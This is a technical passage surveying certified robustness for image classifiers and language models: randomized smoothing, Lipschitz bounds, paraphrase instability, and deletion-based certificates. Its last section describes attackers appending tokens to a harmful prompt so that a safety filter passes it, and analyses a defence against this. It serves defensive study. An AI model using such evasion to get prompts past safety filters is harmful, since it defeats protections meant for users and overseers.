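| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| σ = 1 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
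| Chosen per image, Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Chosen per image, Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

With 10,000 votes at σ = 0.5, no image can get a radius above 1.60, so the zero at radius 2 doesn't mean that those predictions are unstable.

### Choosing the noise for each image

Some images tolerate more noise than others, so it makes sense to choose σ separately for each. But an attacker could then change the image slightly so that the program chooses a different σ. The proof would no longer apply, because it compares two inputs under the same noise.

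Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate holds within any ball where the choice of σ stays the same. They choose σ with a second smoothed classifier, whose own certificate gives the radius of such a ball. The final radius is the smaller of the two certificates' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

They report relative improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5 over Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts the noise. But in the table, fixed noise of σ = 0.5 is better than their method at every radius up to 1.5. Adaptive noise is useful only if one classifier has to cover both small and large radii.

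### Faster votes and discarded votes

In Lin and colleagues' tests on a data-centre graphics processor, collecting 100,000 votes on one ImageNet photograph took 123.5 seconds. Certifying all 50,000 images in the standard validation set this way would take about 71 days. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-power computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took over 11 minutes even with a small network.

A bound that holds at every stage of the vote can save time by letting us stop as soon as the result is clear. Voracek used such a bound to reduce the time per ImageNet photograph to 24.9 seconds, with little change in certified accuracy.

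Lin and colleagues replace the noisy votes altogether. They run the network once, approximate it by a linear function near the input, and estimate how noise would affect the scores. They then draw samples from a simple distribution fitted to that estimate and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to those samples. This takes 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it takes 0.7 seconds, compared with 9.8 for ordinary smoothing.

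Their bound covers the error from sampling the fitted distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the real votes, so the radii they report are estimates, not certificates for the smoothed classifier. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that this difference is large. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires at least 97.7% of the votes, and their method reports that 75.2% of test images are classified correctly with this radius. When they sampled the real votes on a network trained without noise, only 0.8% of images reached a radius of 0.5, which requires 84.1% of the votes.

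Discarding some of the votes can also invalidate a certificate. A program might ignore noisy copies that the network labels with low confidence and calculate p from the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose inputs lie on a line, σ is 1, and we discard every noisy copy between −1 and 1. The network labels copies below −1 "low" and copies above 1 "high".

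At x = −0.1, 18.4% of all copies vote "low" and 13.6% vote "high". "Low" therefore gets 57.6% of the votes we keep, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the winner changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. The radius is too large because the share of votes we discard changes as the input moves, and the proof doesn't cover that case. If we count discarded copies in the total and use the formula for two classes, we get (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

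Khilji and colleagues prove that the shortcut is valid if the copies we keep come from a fixed convex set, such as a box. The shortcut is not valid in general, and they found label changes inside the radii claimed for a published filter. Counting the discarded copies is always valid and takes no extra runs of the network.

### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink with dimension

A change of at most ε in each of d input values can have an ℓ2 norm of up to ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. An ℓ2 radius of 1 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 4.6 grey levels on CIFAR-10 but only about two-thirds of a grey level on a 224 × 224 colour image.

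For Gaussian smoothing, no better conversion is possible from p alone. For example, a base classifier that compares the sum of all pixel values with a threshold has a flat boundary. Smoothing doesn't move that boundary, so the ℓ2 certificate equals the true margin r. Changing all d values by r/√d in the same direction reaches the boundary.

More noise does not solve the problem. Certifying the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, but 12.2 on the larger image. Reaching 12.2 would take a σ of at least 3.2 even if all 100,000 votes agreed, and that is more than three times the range from black to white. Other kinds of noise may not help either. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which converting Gaussian ℓ2 radii to ℓ∞ radii gave the best certified ℓ∞ results of any smoothing method.

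Lipschitz certificates in the ℓ2 norm shrink in the same way when converted to ℓ∞, but they can still be useful on small images. The largest LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 55.8% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. The best network from certified training reached 66.0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but its ordinary accuracy was lower (83.5% compared with 92.7%).

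### Averages that reward easy images

Some papers on smoothing summarise results with the average certified radius over the test images, counting the radius as 0 for misclassified images. This average can favour a much less accurate classifier. Suppose one classifier labels every image correctly with a radius of 0.6, and another labels only 35% of the images correctly, each with a radius of 1.9. The second has the higher average, about 0.67.

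A given increase in p adds more to the radius when the image is already easy. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 0.70 to a radius that was already large, as much as an image with no certificate gains when p rises from 0.50 to 0.92.

A constant classifier also scores well on average certified radius, as it does on the averages that Béthune and colleagues studied. On CIFAR-10, it classifies only about 10% of the images correctly, but its average radius with 100,000 votes is 0.38σ, or 3.8 for σ = 10. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii, as in the tables above, exposes such failures.

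### Choosing between the two methods

On ImageNet, smoothing with a denoiser has much higher certified accuracy than the best Lipschitz network. Sun and colleagues report 64.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. They don't report a result at 36/255, but a certificate at 0.5 also covers every smaller radius, so their accuracy there must be at least as high.

| | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | Denoiser and smoothing, σ = 0.5 |
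|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 41.0% (57.0% for the 36/255 network) | 74.4% |
| Certified at radius 1 | 22.4% | 52.4% |
| Certified at radius 36/255 | 41.2% | at least 64.4% |
| Runs per certificate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Chance of a false certificate, ignoring rounding | none | at most 0.1% |

The difference is much smaller on CIFAR-10. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies 57.0% of images at radius 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 86.6%. The largest LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% at radius 108/255 (about 0.42), but its ordinary accuracy is 92.7%. Smoothing's advantage on ImageNet may come mostly from the denoiser and classifier it can use, since a Lipschitz network can't include ordinary pretrained components.

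Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more votes. With 100,000 unanimous votes, however, lowering the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the votes restores the original radius. The number of runs is a more serious problem for systems that must respond in real time. Hu and colleagues note that it has also limited most tests of smoothing to 1,000 images or fewer. The sampling error with 1,000 images is about 3 percentage points, far less than the difference between the methods at radius 1 on ImageNet.

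A Lipschitz certificate covers the network that produced the scores, while a smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which needs a vote over noisy copies of the image for every prediction. Running the base classifier once on the original image is faster, but the certificate does not cover its answer, which a tiny perturbation may still change.

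## Do these results carry over to language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and scores each token in the list on how likely it is to come next. Choosing the token with the highest score is classification, so the answer must jump somewhere between two prompts that get different answers, as it does with digital images. But margins, radii and certificates all depend on a measure of distance, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two pieces of text.

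### What counts as a small change to a text?

*Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma et al., 2024) compares "I am happy" with "I am sad". Changing one word reverses the sentiment but keeps the sentence structure, so a sentiment classifier should change its label and a classifier of sentence structure should not. No single distance can therefore be used to decide, for every task, which changes are small enough to ignore.

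The simplest way to measure the distance between two sentences is to count the edits needed to turn one into the other. By this measure, "I am happy" is closer to "I am sad" than to "I feel great", even though only "I feel great" has the same sentiment.

Another option is to measure the distance between embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent tokens. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences, so their vectors can be close together. Also, most points between the vectors don't correspond to any text. A certified ball around a sentence may therefore contain no other sentence, in which case the certificate is true but useless.

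The right test of whether a rewording is harmless is whether it keeps the meaning, but someone has to judge that. Word-swapping attacks can change the meaning even when they are designed to preserve it. Sun, Ma and colleagues suspect that the alterations changed the correct label of some film reviews in their tests, in which case a changed prediction would not be an error.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

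Embeddings are vectors, so we could try to use a Lipschitz constant to certify a radius around them. Self-attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, makes this difficult. Apart from some linear maps, it replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. In the standard version, each vector's weight is proportional to the exponential of its dot product with the vector being replaced.

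Suppose a sequence has three tokens, represented by the numbers 0, R and −R. For the first token, every product is 0, so the three weights are equal and the average is 0. If we increase the first number slightly, the weight shifts towards R, and the average rises (2R² + 1)/3 times as fast as the number itself. This factor is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be as large as we like, the factor has no upper bound.

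*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this for standard attention in general. Von Berg and colleagues note that their law of robustness for classifiers suits transformers well because it doesn't require the score to be Lipschitz.

A Lipschitz constant does exist if the inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is not a significant restriction, because real models have only finitely many possible inputs. But a useful certificate needs a small constant. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds on this constant grow with sequence length and the size of the inputs. Multiplying these bounds over many layers makes the certificates smaller still.

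Kim and colleagues also propose a version of attention with a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs of a given length. Its weights fall with the squared distance between two vectors after the same linear map is applied to both. Each token is at distance zero from itself, so tokens far away get almost no weight. In the example with R = 10, the first token's average stays almost equal to its own number, and the factor is about 1. The proven bound still grows with length. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies it by about 1.9 in the ℓ∞ norm and 18.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

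### Measuring distance inside the network

Sun, Ma and colleagues measure distance in one of the network's hidden layers, so they don't have to choose a distance between texts. For two labelled examples, they divide the difference between the network's losses by the distance between the hidden layer's outputs. If two reviews have losses of 0.1 and 2.1 and their hidden-layer outputs are 4 apart, the ratio is 0.5. A network is ε-knowledge continuous at that layer if the average ratio over pairs of examples is below ε. Because this is an average over the data, rather than a maximum over all inputs like a Lipschitz constant, a few very unstable texts hardly affect it.

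They derive a probabilistic certificate from this definition. Among texts within a distance δ of some reference set, it limits the share whose loss differs greatly from the set's. The proof requires a lower bound on the share of all texts that lie within δ of the set, but the bound it uses is justified only if δ is more than 0.59 times the largest distance in the layer. Suppose the set contains one text in 1,000 and all the others are nearly the maximum distance away. Only 0.1% of texts are then within a tenth of that distance, but the bound gives more than 99%. The proof therefore doesn't establish the certificate for small perturbations.

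Sun, Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that the certificate concerns hidden outputs, so we may learn little about text from it unless we can convert those outputs back into sentences. They add that it doesn't cover inputs from outside the data distribution, which include some attacks on large language models.

The definition is more useful as a training penalty. Sun, Ma and colleagues trained three language models to classify film reviews and then attacked them by swapping words in the reviews. The penalty raised accuracy under attack from 47.9% to 75.1% for BERT, from 63.9% to 87.8% for GPT-2 and from 53.9% to 89.3% for T5, without lowering accuracy on unaltered reviews. A stronger attack might cause more errors.

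### Harmless changes that alter the answer

Tests of current language models usually reword a question or change its layout. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on several versions of each question from four collections. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions, and two automatic checks removed those that seemed to ask something different. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, people agreed that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing. The models always output their most probable next token, so random sampling could not cause different answers.

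The table shows three models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The last column gives the accuracy of the most common answer across all versions of a question.

| Model | Original wording | Average over all wordings | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7% | 58.3% | 60.3% |

GPT-4.1 and the smallest Qwen model lost almost the same amount, so some of the loss may come from faulty rewordings. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check did not change their conclusions.

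Results on individual questions were less stable than the averages. Across the models and collections, up to 47% of questions got conflicting results from different wordings. For up to 23%, the most common result differed from the result for the original wording. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and declining to answer, which were graded separately on factual questions. In one factual collection, GPT-3.5's most common result differed from its original result on 21.8% of questions, but it was right on only 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% by majority, so at least 5.9% of the questions must have switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

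Layout can matter even more. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but it averaged 69.3% over all the characters, so most of them did little harm. A larger Llama model was no more stable. Stating the separator in the prompt helped, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points.

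Some of this apparent fragility comes from how researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed options. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another language model graded Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

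But individual answers can change between templates even when the average stays steady. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six collections. The grade was the same under all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% in a collection of difficult science questions. These figures include questions that were answered wrongly under every template.

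Stability also varies independently of accuracy. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that a model answering questions about medical images was 78.7% accurate, yet rewording the questions changed 74% of its predictions. Further training reduced that share to 13%. Withholding answers to the fifth of questions on which the model was least certain reduced the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3% and the share of answers changed by rewording from 12.1% to 5.7%. Training on varied instructions doesn't remove the problem in general. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when a valid instruction uses unfamiliar wording.

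None of these tests searches for the worst wording, so they resemble noise tests more than attacks. Ordinary rewording changes language models' answers much more often than moderate random noise changed image networks' labels, but we have no common scale for comparing the size of a rewording with the size of the noise.

### A boundary drawn by the prompt

A prompt can also define a new classification task by listing labelled examples. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) used such prompts to plot decision boundaries in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. Each example was a pair of numbers with one of two labels, and a straight line separated the classes. The researchers put 128 examples in the prompt and queried the model separately for the label of each point on a 50 × 50 grid.

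All six models, including GPT-4o, divided the plane into irregular fragments, while standard classifiers trained on the same points produced smooth boundaries. More examples improved accuracy but did not remove the fragments. With 32 examples, changing only their order moved the boundary, because the examples are part of the input. Training a model on 1,000 similar tasks made its boundaries smoother, at least when the training changed more than the final layer. These models are old, and reading coordinates as text is an unusual task, so these results may not apply to how current models classify sentences.

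### Certificates for edited text

We can't add Gaussian noise to words, but we can repeatedly delete words at random, classify what is left each time, and choose the most common label. Suppose we delete each word with probability q, and the most common label makes up a share p of the results.

1. An attacker replaces k words.
2. With probability qᵏ, we delete all k of them. What remains is then the same as if the attacker had changed nothing.
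3. The winning label's share therefore falls by at most 1 − qᵏ. The label cannot change if p − (1 − qᵏ) is more than ½.

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.99, replacing any six words cannot change the label, because 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.521, which is above one half. A similar argument covers any six insertions, deletions or replacements. For a text of 200 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10³⁹ ways to replace six words, too many to check one by one.

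The votes take fairly little compute. If all of them agree, 217 are enough to certify the label against six word replacements with a 0.1% chance of error. More votes cannot extend the certificate to seven, because the chance that all seven replaced words are deleted is 0.9⁷, which is below ½. Certifying seven requires deleting more words, which leaves the classifier less text to use.

| Edits to cover | Share of words to delete, at least | Words left of 200, on average |
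|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 6 | 89.1% | 22 |
| 10 | 93.3% | 13 |
| 50 | 98.6% | 3 |

Twenty randomly chosen words may be enough to tell that a review is angry, but they are rarely enough to understand a question. A certificate that the label stays the same when any one word is replaced also covers changing "happy" to "sad". When that change should alter the label, the certificate proves that the classifier is wrong on at least one of the two texts.

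We can avoid this by allowing only swaps between synonyms. Each noisy copy then replaces every word with a random entry from that word's synonym list. If the lists for a word and its substitute each have ten entries and share nine, the two texts can receive the same random word at that position with probability 0.9, and the formula above applies with q = 0.9. If the lists are identical, no number of swaps can change the vote. Sun, Ma and colleagues point out that the guarantees of smoothing methods for language depend strongly on the type of change. The rewordings in Faghih and colleagues' test could restructure a sentence, which a certificate for synonym swaps doesn't cover.

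### Filtering prompts

An input filter is a classifier that blocks harmful prompts before a language model answers them. An attacker may add words to a harmful prompt so that the filter labels it harmless. If the attacker can add at most 20 tokens, all at the end, a simple defence is to run the filter on the prompt as received and on the 20 versions made by erasing its last 1 to 20 tokens, and to block the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these 21 versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags the original, no added ending of up to 20 tokens can get it through. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ such endings.

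The number of checks rises quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere. For a received prompt of 100 tokens with up to three additions, the filter must check 166,751 versions. More checks also mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts at each length, checking 21 versions could block up to 21% of harmless prompts.

The guarantee applies only to harmful prompts that the filter recognises without the additions. If it recognises 95% of them, the other 5% have no protection, and an attacker can also reword the request. The guarantee doesn't cover the language model's answers either, so a prompt correctly labelled harmless can still get a false or harmful answer.

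Certifying the answer itself would be much harder. A 200-token answer involves 200 successive choices, and changing any of them can alter everything that follows. Proving that all 200 stay the same would be stricter than necessary, because many different wordings can be correct. For questions with short answers, we could instead ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer, which Faghih and colleagues found can improve accuracy. This resembles smoothing but gives no certificate, because the smoothing proof depends on how the noise around two inputs overlaps, and nobody knows how the rewordings of one question overlap with those of another.
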